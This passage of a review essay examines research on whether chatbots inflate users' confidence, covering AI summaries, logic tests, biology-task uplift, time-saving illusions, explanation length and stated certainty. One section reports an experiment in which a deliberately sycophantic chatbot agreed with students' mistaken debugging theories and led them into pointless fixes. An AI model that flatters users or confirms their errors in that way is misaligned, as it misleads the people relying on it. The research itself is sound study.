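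In the first experiment, the friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and the 1,104 participants researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT before writing their advice. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes this experiment and several of the others. In a second experiment, 1,979 people each typed a single query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, to remove differences in what the two tools happened to find. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, this time for advice about a healthier lifestyle.

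People who used AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt it was less their own. The advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less likely to follow it, according to Price (2025) in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*.

This is the opposite of what should happen if chatbots give people a stronger illusion of knowledge than web search does. The chatbot users felt they had learned less, and what they wrote suggests they were right. The second experiment also bears on why searching the web inflates confidence. Everyone typed a query, but only some people then had websites to look through, so a difference between the groups fits better with the idea that the added confidence comes from finding the answer oneself.

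Adding links to a chatbot's answers didn't change the pattern. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, Melumad and Yun gave about 800 people a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked a link.

This is hard to apply to practical tasks, because people can feel they have learned little and still feel sure of success. Someone with a ten-step plan for a vegetable bed may know that they couldn't repeat it from memory and still expect an excellent crop, because the plan will be on their phone. Melumad and Yun asked about learning, which bears on unaided ability, and didn't have participants grow anything. Short advice may also be good advice for a gardener. Hedrih points out another weakness, that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so they had little reason to read beyond the summary.

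A longer study with fewer people had a similar result for knowledge. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked 80 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, half with ChatGPT and half with Google. The researchers told the Google group how to turn off Google's AI summaries. The participants already knew something about the subject. At the end, they took a test that included reading a nutrition label, judging other people's meal plans and writing one of their own.

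The ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9. This difference could easily be chance (P = 0.069, apparently on the more lenient one-sided test). Only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed the study, and those who stuck with ChatGPT to the end may have been unusual. The groups differed more on the question about the nutrition label. Between the start and end of the study, the share answering it correctly fell from about 64% to 57% in the ChatGPT group and rose from about 62% to 95% in the Google group. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label, which Google users could find easily. Mittal and colleagues noticed this difference while looking through the individual questions, so it needs repeating with more people.

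Mittal and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but the diaries contain some clues to it. ChatGPT users described checking information less often than Google users did, seven times in 98 diary entries compared with 31 times in 140. Google users mentioned a source's credibility in 43 entries, and ChatGPT users in none. Yet both groups were about equally likely to end a session satisfied, at 88% of entries with ChatGPT and 89% with Google.

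Unwarranted confidence would produce roughly this pattern of less checking, the same satisfaction and perhaps less knowledge. The pattern isn't proof, because people can be satisfied with an answer without being sure of it. In three ChatGPT entries, the writer mentioned intending to check something but gave no sign of having done so, and one user wrote that health information wasn't something to trust a chatbot with. Some people evidently had doubts but didn't act on them. A page of search results names several sources, while a chatbot's single answer gives the reader less to compare.

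The ChatGPT entries were also more likely to describe getting something ready to use, such as a meal plan or a shopping list (47%, compared with 6% of the Google entries). One participant asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain and got a meal plan, followed by a grocery list. The plan may be good, and someone who only wants dinner may be better off with it. But a person who judges their own knowledge of nutrition by the quality of the plan could overestimate what they know, because ChatGPT wrote it.

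### Guided repair, cooking, assembly and software

A chatbot can also guide someone through a job as they do it, which a manual can't. Frederiksen (2026), in *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions*, had 20 people at a university repair a box of wires by talking to an animated robot face. They reported the colour of a sticker, connected the wires the robot named, and checked that a lamp came on. Nineteen succeeded. Afterwards, they rated their ability at 4.95 on average, apparently on a seven-point scale. That rating looks reasonable for people who had just done the job, but the study had no comparison group using a manual or a video, so it isn't clear how much the conversation contributed.

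Frederiksen compared these results with an earlier online version, in which people connected virtual wires. Everyone succeeded online, and nearly everyone did with the real box. Yet people who handled real wires rated the system's trustworthiness and competence at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.7 online. Frederiksen suggests that they were more worried about making a mistake. If so, handling real equipment can make people more cautious even when the advice is good and the attempt goes well. This is weak evidence, because the two versions used small groups of different people.

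Guidance during the task can also raise confidence in a way that printed instructions can't. *Vid2Coach* (2025) reports a small test of an AI system that turns how-to videos into step-by-step guidance for blind people and monitors their progress. Five participants finished a recipe with the system, and one did in the comparison condition. Participants made 58.5% fewer mistakes with the system and rated their own performance at 6.1 rather than 3.6. When asked why they rated themselves higher, they said the system had kept confirming that they were on track.

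In this case the participants were mostly on track, so their added confidence was justified. But they were judging their work partly by the system's approval, and they might have felt just as sure if it had approved a mistake. A printed recipe gives no approval, so a cook using one has to look for other signs that the dish is going well.

AI tools often make mistakes when interpreting manuals. Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*Lost in Instructions*, 2026) interviewed 15 blind people about assembling, operating and troubleshooting household products, and separately watched blind users attempt such tasks with manuals and AI tools. None of the users they watched completed a task independently, and they got fewer than half of the steps right. In one example, ChatGPT looked at a photo of an assembly manual, got the shape of one part wrong and wrongly described another as a metal mesh. A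 sighted person could have compared the description with the part in their hand. The participants still regarded the manual as the most authoritative source, so their trouble seems to have come from lacking a good way to use it rather than from trusting the AI too much.

It may sometimes be better to use AI to rewrite the manual than to ask a chatbot about it. In *Restructure This*, Feng, Tandan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newcomers to open-source software, which anyone may help to write. Some used a project's original documents with help from ChatGPT, and others used a guide that an AI system had made by reorganising the documents into short tasks with text and video. Those with the guide completed more of their tasks and found the work less mentally demanding. The system lets the people who run a project correct the guide before newcomers see it, so newcomers don't have to spot the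 AI's mistakes alone. The study is little more than an encouraging start, because it was small and did not compare participants' confidence with their results.

### How large a proper trial would have to be

A trial that compared a chatbot, a manual and a video on overestimation would need far more people than most of these studies had. Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-point difference in overestimation between two groups. Each person states their chance of success as a percentage and then either succeeds or fails. If about half succeed, and stated chances typically differ from the average by 25 points, the gap between a person's prediction and their result will have a standard deviation of about 56 points. (This assumes that predictions are unrelated to results. Better predictions would reduce the spread.) For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the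 standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.56^2}{0.10^2} \approx 490$$

people in each group, or nearly 1,500 for all three. Scoring the work from 0 to 100 instead of passing or failing it would help a great deal. With a standard deviation of 30 points, about 140 people per group would be enough. That is still nearly twice as many as Hong and colleagues had in each group, but each person might need to spend only an hour on the task.

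The task would have to be moderately difficult. In the Active Site trial, so few people completed the core tasks that even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed, while nearly everyone in Frederiksen's study managed the repair, which left little room for overconfidence. Replacing a tap or patching a wall would probably be suitable, provided that an expert inspects the work without knowing which instructions each person used. The researchers would also have to ask for people's predictions after they have seen the instructions but before they touch the tools, because holding the equipment for even a minute can change those predictions.

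## How well chatbot users judge their own results

Two research teams came closest to running the missing trial, but they used written problems instead of practical work on taps or walls. Both measured how well people did with a chatbot and how well they thought they had done, and both also tested people without one. One team reported that chatbot users badly overestimated their scores, while the other reported that chatbot users were less overconfident than people who had only the internet.

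### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 2025, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*). The problems require no knowledge of law, and only 13 participants had taken the test before. ChatGPT, running the now superseded GPT-4o, appeared in a panel beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one prompt before they could answer.

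Most users had the chatbot solve the problems for them. About three-quarters of the nearly 12,000 prompts were copies or near-copies of the problem, and 145 people said they relied heavily on the chatbot, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues got 13.0 problems right on average but guessed 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5 that the researchers round up to four. The average guess was higher than the best score, which was 16.

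The researchers' comparison group was 3,543 people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested on the same problems without help. This group averaged 9.45. ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised people's scores by about 3.5 points, and its users overestimated their scores by about the same amount.

People overestimate themselves on hard tests even without help, so the chatbot may not be the cause of the overestimation. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong among their ChatGPT users as in the group tested years earlier. That comparison is shaky because the two groups consisted of different people, and the earlier group answered a slightly different question, without the opening words "Using the AI".

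### What people without the chatbot thought

The second study by Fernandes and colleagues is a better test because it had its own comparison group working without AI. Of the 452 people analysed, 245 used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone on the same 20 problems. The researchers promised everyone a small bonus for accurately guessing their score, in case participants in the first study hadn't bothered to think about theirs.

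| Average | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Guessed score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimation | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The people without a chatbot overestimated themselves just as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and people's guesses of their own scores by 3.5. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the chatbot's effect on overestimation between a decrease of 0.9 points and an increase of 0.7, so a large increase is unlikely.

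This makes it hard to defend the title of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The release also says that the ChatGPT users "all overestimated" their performance, but the researchers report that some guessed very accurately.

Fernandes and colleagues attribute the difference between their two studies to the smaller samples in the second, which made its estimates less precise. That may be part of the explanation, but a comparison group recruited for the same study, with the same instructions and bonus, is much more informative than one from years earlier. One weakness of the newer comparison is that the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but five of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. It is unclear whether the people who rushed judged their scores better or worse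 than the rest.

The ratings people gave after each answer reflect better on the chatbot than their final guesses do. Combining the figures in the table gives an average confidence of about 75 without AI, when 49% of answers were right, and about 85 with ChatGPT, when 67% were right. By this measure, excess confidence fell from roughly 27 points to 18. These gaps are only rough because the confidence slider ran from "unsure" to "certain".

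Final guesses and single ratings may differ because people working alone became less confident when they thought about the whole test. They rated their answers at about 75 one by one but then guessed that 68% were right, while ChatGPT users did not lower their estimates in this way.

In both groups, people's confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. ChatGPT users were only 3.4 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and people working alone only 4.5 points. Their doubts would therefore have been little help in deciding which of the 20 answers to check again.

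### Faith in the chatbot

In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people, before and after the test, how many problems they would solve with the chatbot, how many they would solve without it, and how many it would solve by itself. The researchers then ran ChatGPT on the problems 100 times to measure how well it did alone.

| Expected score out of 20 | Before the test | After the test | Measured |
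|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (the older group) |
| ChatGPT by itself | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The spread of the answers shows that a few people entered impossible scores above 20 for ChatGPT by itself, which slightly inflates that row. People still clearly overrated the chatbot, by about as much as they overrated their own scores when using it. Much of their error about their own scores seems to have come from overrating the chatbot, since someone who believes ChatGPT gets nearly 18 out of 20 problems right and copies most of its answers will expect to score 16 or 17.

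People's guesses about their scores with ChatGPT started three points too high and were slightly higher after they had worked through 20 problems. This fits Moore and Healy's account, in which people with only a vague impression of their performance rely on what they expected. The ChatGPT users could hardly tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and nobody marked their work during the test, so they had little reason to revise their guesses.

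Their estimate of what they could do without the chatbot didn't change either. It stayed at 11.6, about five points below their estimate with the chatbot. So an hour or so of producing better answers with ChatGPT did not lead people to think they had become better at logic. They may have overestimated their unaided ability from the start, though, since the older group averaged only 9.5.

The distinction was probably easy to make here because the questions came as a pair and people could see that ChatGPT was doing the reasoning. Someone who fits a tap by following a chatbot's instructions does all the physical work, so they may find it harder to judge how much of the success was their own.

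### Who overestimated most

Kruger and Dunning's logic test also had 20 problems. According to PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023), the weakest quarter of students got about 10 right and the strongest quarter about 17, but both groups guessed that they had got about 14 right.

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users at all score levels overestimated their results. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 but guessed 15.3, while the 22 people with the top score of 16 guessed 17.7 on average. The lowest scorers still overestimated the most, but the top scorers no longer underestimated themselves.

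Fernandes and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. They define the effect more narrowly than most people do, using a model in which each person has a skill level θ. The share of problems the person gets right is Φ(θ), where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The share they *think* they got right is

$$\text{estimated share} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

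The bias b raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ represents how little people know about their own skill. When σ is above 1, it pulls all the estimates toward one half, so weak performers overestimate by more than they would from the bias alone. Fernandes and colleagues say a Dunning-Kruger effect exists only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

In the second study, the best estimates were b = 0.75 and σ = 1.53 without AI, and b = 0.63 and σ = 1.13 with ChatGPT. With these values, the model's formula predicts what a weak and a strong performer would guess.

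| Actual score out of 20 | Predicted guess without AI | Predicted guess with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| 13.8 | 15.9 | 16.8 |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates by about three points more than the stronger one; with ChatGPT, the difference is a little under two points. "Disappeared" is too strong a word for the effect in the second study, where the plausible range for σ with ChatGPT ran from 0.93 to 1.36. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect by this definition, as well as values about as high as σ without AI.

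When most people paste in the question and accept the answer, their scores depend mainly on ChatGPT, and their own skill at logic makes less difference to the score and to how well they can judge it. A flatter pattern could therefore appear even if weak performers became no better at judging their results. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may have made people about equally skilled while leaving them equally unaware of how they had done.

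Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people overestimate their scores less when a task becomes easier, and ChatGPT made this one much easier. According to the model, someone who scores 13.3 without AI should guess about 15.6, an overestimate of 2.3, but ChatGPT users with that average score overestimated by 3.8. They were therefore more overconfident than people who did equally well alone, though probably no more overconfident than they would have been without the chatbot. The second comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. But a manager or teacher who sees only the finished work should expect a chatbot user to overrate it more than someone who did equally good work alone.

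People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, which account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. These people scored no better on the problems, and in the second study their confidence was also a less reliable indicator of which answers were right. People's ratings of how well they could evaluate AI critically or use it in practice correlated more weakly with overestimation, and only one of those four correlations was statistically significant.

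Participants rated their own AI literacy, so people who generally think highly of themselves would tend both to rate their literacy highly and to guess a high test score. The researchers didn't give the AI literacy questionnaire to the group without AI, so they couldn't check whether people who rate their literacy highly also overestimate themselves when they work without AI. The result is still a reason to doubt that a course on how language models work would alone make users better judges of their results.

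### Ninety minutes on a biology problem

The logic problems took a couple of minutes each. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices much harder questions and much more time. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which produces data for training AI, or at SecureBio, a research organisation. They used eight sets of biology problems that people could do at a computer. Novices had up to an hour and a half for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

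Ten of the participants, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, did many problems each, alternating between using only the internet and also using chatbots. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience typically did one longer task, either with or without chatbots. The chatbot users could choose between several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Every half hour, everyone recorded their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100.

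After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with chatbots, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the chatbot users as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Many questions required people to pick out every true statement from a list, so a single mistake made the whole answer wrong.

The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for the one set where chatbots didn't help. The internet group averaged 0.58 out of 1 and the chatbot group 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is weak evidence because the instructions for that task accidentally left out a section, but a novice who already has the right document may gain less from a chatbot than one who has to search for it.

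Confidence rose along with accuracy, and chatbot users were more confident than the internet group at every half-hour check. Both groups were far too confident, but Zhang and colleagues found that above a stated confidence of 40%, chatbot users scored higher than equally confident internet users. Among people who said they were 100% sure, chatbot users scored about 0.45 on average and internet users about 0.35.

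A calibration curve compares people who state the same confidence, so this doesn't show that chatbots reduced overconfidence overall. Chatbot users stated very high confidence much more often. Their ratings bunched between 90 and 100, while the internet group's were more spread out. In the following example, the scores of 45% and 35% at full confidence are real and the other numbers are invented.

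| Per 100 answers | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% sure | 20 answers, 7 right | 80 answers, 36 right |
| 50% sure | 80 answers, 12 right | 20 answers, 5 right |
| Average confidence | 60% | 90% |
| Right overall | 19% | 41% |
| Average overconfidence | 41 points | 49 points |
| Completely sure and wrong | 13 | 44 |

In this example, the chatbot users are right more often at both levels of confidence and get more than twice as many answers right overall. They are also more overconfident on average, and they are certain of a wrong answer more than three times as often. Zhang and colleagues don't report the average gap between confidence and score, so their published results don't show whether this happened in their study. The results do show that when people said they were 100% sure, chatbot users were right somewhat more often than internet users, but both groups were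 right less than half the time.

Even that finding is somewhat uncertain, because the scores at full confidence are approximate and have no margins of error. Ten people did most of the problems, so one or two with unusual habits could have shifted the curve. These ten were paid by the hour with no bonus for accuracy, so they had little reason to think hard about whether they were 90% or 70% sure.

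### How both results can be right

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Fernandes and colleagues emphasise that chatbot users greatly overestimated their total scores, but people working alone overestimated theirs at least as much. Zhang and colleagues emphasise how often people were right at a given level of confidence. ChatGPT users also appear to have been less overconfident than people without it when they rated single logic answers. Neither study offers good evidence that using a chatbot made people worse at judging the results they got with its help.

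The comparison groups also differed. Those in the logic studies had no help, while those in the biology study could use the internet. Experiments by Fisher and his colleagues suggest that searching the web can itself inflate people's sense of what they know, so chatbot users may look better calibrated when compared with web searchers than with people who had no help.

The difficulty of the tasks probably explains why the biology novices were so much more overconfident than the logic solvers. People tend to overestimate most when they do badly, and 17% is a very low score for someone who feels nearly certain. A chatbot can also make a hard question feel easier than it is. Chatbot users rated the biology tasks as easier than the internet group did. This was partly correct, since they did better, but they still got most answers wrong.

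Having several chatbots and plenty of time may also have given the biology novices more reason to doubt the answers they got. About half of the chatbot users expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, a comparison that someone using a single chatbot can't make, and 83% tried to verify an answer at least once. The chatbot users' biology scores rose over time on most sets of problems, while the internet group's mostly stayed flat, so the extra hours helped. But neither study varied the number of models or the time allowed, so these explanations are guesses.

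People in both studies worked without finding out whether their answers were right, whereas the novices in the Active Site trial could see that their cells had died.

Overestimation also depends on how good the chatbot is, because a better model can raise users' scores without making them more self-aware. If ChatGPT had solved all 20 logic problems, a user who copied every answer and guessed that 17 were right would have been underconfident. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so a repeat of the logic studies would probably find less overestimation. But people use today's models for harder problems, where they may be just as overconfident as the biology novices were.

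### Imagined time savings

People also misjudge how long a task will take with a chatbot. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 600 people predicted how long small tasks would take them, and 1,001 people, some of whom had also made predictions, did such tasks with or without GPT-4o. The tasks all took less than five minutes and included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and explaining how to boil an egg. The researchers left out wrong and careless answers before comparing times.

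| Average time | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The time people actually saved was small enough to be due to chance (P = 0.07). On the easier half of the tasks, they took ten seconds longer with the chatbot, mainly because writing a prompt took more time than it saved. People predicted their unaided times almost perfectly but overestimated how much time the chatbot would save. They expected much less help from another person, even one described as highly intelligent, who they thought would save them only about 11 seconds. Much of the error in the logic study also seems to have come from misjudging the chatbot.

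They were partly right about effort. On a seven-point scale, they expected the chatbot to make the work 0.90 points easier, and people who used it reported 0.62 points less effort than those who worked alone. A task that feels easier may also seem faster, which could help the mistaken belief persist.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with 1,237 people. On a logic task, people expected the chatbot to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer. GPT-4o tended to give long answers that were hard to follow, so people spent most of the time working out what it meant. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, the ChatGPT group also took longer, at about 52 minutes compared with about 25 for the group without AI, but it had an extra questionnaire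 to fill in.

Brief use of the chatbot made people worse at judging whether it saved time. Yu and colleagues had a new group of people do two tasks, either alone or with the chatbot, and then choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was. Because people did only two short tasks before choosing, the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

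The experiments show that people can judge their own speed well and still misjudge how using a chatbot will affect it. These timings are weak evidence about repairs or programs that a novice couldn't complete alone, where a chatbot might save hours. People who misjudge how long a task will take also don't necessarily misjudge whether they will succeed at it.

### Koch's proposal

Koch argues that AI separates four things that used to go together: the quality of people's work, their understanding, their opinion of their own ability, and the accuracy of that opinion. Koch proposes that AI improves people's work much more than their understanding, and that they judge their ability by the work. Their opinion of their ability would then rise about as much as the work improves, while the accuracy of that opinion would stay the same or get worse. Koch expects the separation to be smaller for people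 with expertise, outside feedback or a habit of reflection, and greatest where work is easy to judge on the surface but the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect.

Koch states that the gap between actual and self-assessed performance widens with AI, citing Fernandes and colleagues as the central evidence. The figures Koch uses come from their first study, which had no comparison group of its own. In their second study, the gap was no wider with ChatGPT than without it.

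One part of Koch's proposal fits the study by Fernandes and colleagues very well, since people's guesses at their scores rose by almost exactly as much as the scores did. But the same would happen if people judged fairly accurately how much the chatbot had helped them and were overconfident for the usual reasons. Researchers would have to measure understanding to tell these explanations apart, and Fernandes and colleagues didn't. The one direct hint in their data goes against Koch, because using ChatGPT didn't raise people's estimates of their unaided scores.

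The proposal is also hard to disprove, because it allows accuracy to fall or stay the same. A stricter version would predict that chatbot users overestimate their *unaided* ability more than people who learned in some other way. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports the opposite in a statistics course, where 33% of students who had practised without a chatbot were overconfident about later tests taken without help, compared with 19% of those who had used one freely.

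Two economists, Fisman and Wang (2026), designed a trial to look more directly at people's opinions of their own ability. In *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, they planned to have about 400 students in 22 class sections work with AI, with other people, or in a control group, and then measure how competent the students felt. The group working with other people is useful because anyone who gets help may take some credit for the helper's work. If students feel equally competent after working with a classmate, the cause is probably getting help of any kind, not AI in particular. The students would also need a test without help to show whether any added feeling of competence was warranted.

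## How length, certainty and flattery in an answer raise confidence

In the logic study by Fernandes and colleagues, people overrated ChatGPT by about as much as they overrated their own scores when using it. The way ChatGPT's answers are written may be part of the reason. To test this kind of effect, researchers have changed one feature of an AI system's answers at a time, such as their length, how certain they sound or how readily they agree with the user. These experiments don't all measure the same kind of confidence. Someone can trust a chatbot's answer about a leaking tap without feeling more able to fix the tap.

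### Longer explanations

A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each letter. Steyvers and colleagues took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For trivia questions with short written answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". The people judging the answers didn't see these probabilities.

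The researchers then calculated a calibration error for the model and another for its readers, and called the difference the calibration gap. Readers had the larger error with all three models. Their error was about 0.29 with GPT-3.5, and on the multiple-choice questions most of it came from trusting the model too much.

The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions where it was low, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the final sets correctly. People used to a chatbot being right more often than that would have overestimated the models' accuracy regardless of the explanations.

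The experiments on length avoid this problem because they compare different explanations for the same pool of questions. In them, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and stated the answer and a level of certainty without giving reasons.

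Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The results were 25 times as likely if long explanations raise trust above short ones as if length makes no difference. But long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a result about four times as likely if there is no difference between the two as if there is one.

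Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The long explanations also gave more reasons, and it is usually sensible to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons. But the models produced plausible reasons for wrong answers too, and most readers didn't know enough to check them. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

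This experiment measured trust in the answer, but at the end participants also estimated how many similar questions they would get right. The typical estimate was between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without specialist knowledge scored 35% on such questions. Reading 40 explanations evidently didn't convince most participants that they were experts. However, everyone saw explanations of every length, so these estimates can't show whether long explanations make people feel more knowledgeable.

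### Sounding certain

The same experiments varied how certain the explanation sounded. Readers trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". The evidence for this effect was even stronger than for the effect of length.

The researchers used these phrases regardless of the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" sometimes introduced an answer that the model barely favoured. This probably explains why people's discrimination was worse here than with ordinary explanations, where it was about 0.6. It was better in the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, so hedged answers are a possible remedy.

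People take a model's stated confidence seriously, so it matters whether that confidence is justified. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that more recent models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A novice who relies on a model's stated confidence would therefore be misled most on hard problems, where they are also least able to check the answer.

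The confidence an AI system displays may also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked them to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 alone. For each case, they gave a prediction and their confidence in it. In the middle part, they did this before seeing the AI's prediction and confidence for that case, so any change in their ratings had to come from the cases they had already seen.

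The AI's stated confidence averaged 80.4%. While people worked with it, their average confidence moved about 0.4 of a standard deviation closer to that figure. In the last part, when they worked without the AI, their confidence was still about 0.3 of a standard deviation closer than at the start. Their accuracy stayed at around 64% throughout.

The AI was right on 80% of the cases, so its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. Most participants still became worse calibrated as their confidence moved towards the AI's, because they were less accurate than the AI. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and says they are 72% sure, which makes them 8 points overconfident. If the AI's confidence raises theirs to 78%, they become 14 points overconfident. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were likewise overconfident but still less confident than the AI. If chatbots have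 the same effect, even one that states its own confidence accurately could make a novice too sure of themselves.

But it isn't clear that the AI caused the change. Everyone worked with the same AI, which had the same average confidence throughout, and no comparison group judged all 120 cases without it. Most people started below 80%, so practice alone could have raised their confidence in the same way. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level came down, which practice alone doesn't easily explain. A much better test would be to show one group an AI that averaged 60% confidence and another group an AI that averaged 90%.

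The lasting effect also depended on feedback. People who learned straight away whether each prediction was right moved less towards the AI, and by the last part their shift was too small to rule out chance. Koch cites this experiment as evidence that an AI system's certainty is "socially contagious", but the experiment tested only one level of AI confidence, which is not enough to support that claim. The AI was also a simple statistical model that displayed its certainty as a percentage, whereas chatbots usually express certainty in words, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may work differently.

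### A chatbot that agrees with mistakes

Sycophancy includes praising users and agreeing with them when they are wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied agreement. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs to fix, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality, each with four planted errors. Most of the students had taken an introductory course, but the group averaged only three out of five on a quiz about the basics. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a different chatbot each time.

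Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model that had the solutions identified any misconceptions in the student's message and passed them to the chatbot. The only difference was that the researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic. If a student blamed the wrong part of the program, the sycophantic chatbot tended to agree and help with a pointless repair, while the other tended to correct the student.

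| | More sycophantic | Less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program (100% = all four errors fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of the work spent on over-reliance | 47.4% | 3% |

The difference in performance is large and unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.003). One student who followed the sycophantic chatbot through several failed repairs said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

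The students probably didn't trust the sycophantic chatbot any more than the other one. They followed advice from the two about equally often and put mistaken ideas to them about equally often, but the sycophantic chatbot gave worse advice. Bo and colleagues counted over-reliance only when the chatbot had confirmed a student's mistake, which the less sycophantic one seldom did, so the gap between 47.4% and 3% is partly a result of the definition.

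Before and after each session, the students rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. They became less sure of their mistaken beliefs after using the less sycophantic chatbot, but their confidence in those beliefs did not change significantly after using the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot therefore failed to correct misconceptions, although Bo and colleagues describe it as reinforcing them. The harm seemed smaller among students who used chatbots often, but that comparison divides an already small group.

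The sycophantic chatbot did not appear to raise students' opinion of their own ability. Students were about equally likely with either chatbot to say that it had made them more confident in their ideas, or that they had learned skills for solving such problems in future. They also thought the program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so they had some sense of which attempt had gone better.

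They were much worse at identifying the cause. Bo and colleagues report that 17 of the students (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve of them noticed no difference between the chatbots, and the other five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their own questions were uninformed. That student apparently trusted the chatbot too much, but didn't overrate themselves.

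The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy in everyday use. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much alike when someone just asked what was wrong with the code, so the researchers encouraged students to start with their own theories. Ordinary chatbots also rarely have a hidden list of the user's misconceptions to correct. A novice who describes the symptoms without suggesting a cause may avoid much of the effect.

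### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also agree with people without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. GPT-5.1 chose the sequences for the later rounds.

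Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person in this situation. Suppose someone is deciding between the narrow rule N (even numbers going up by two) and the broad rule B (any even numbers). After an example *d*, the odds should change like this:

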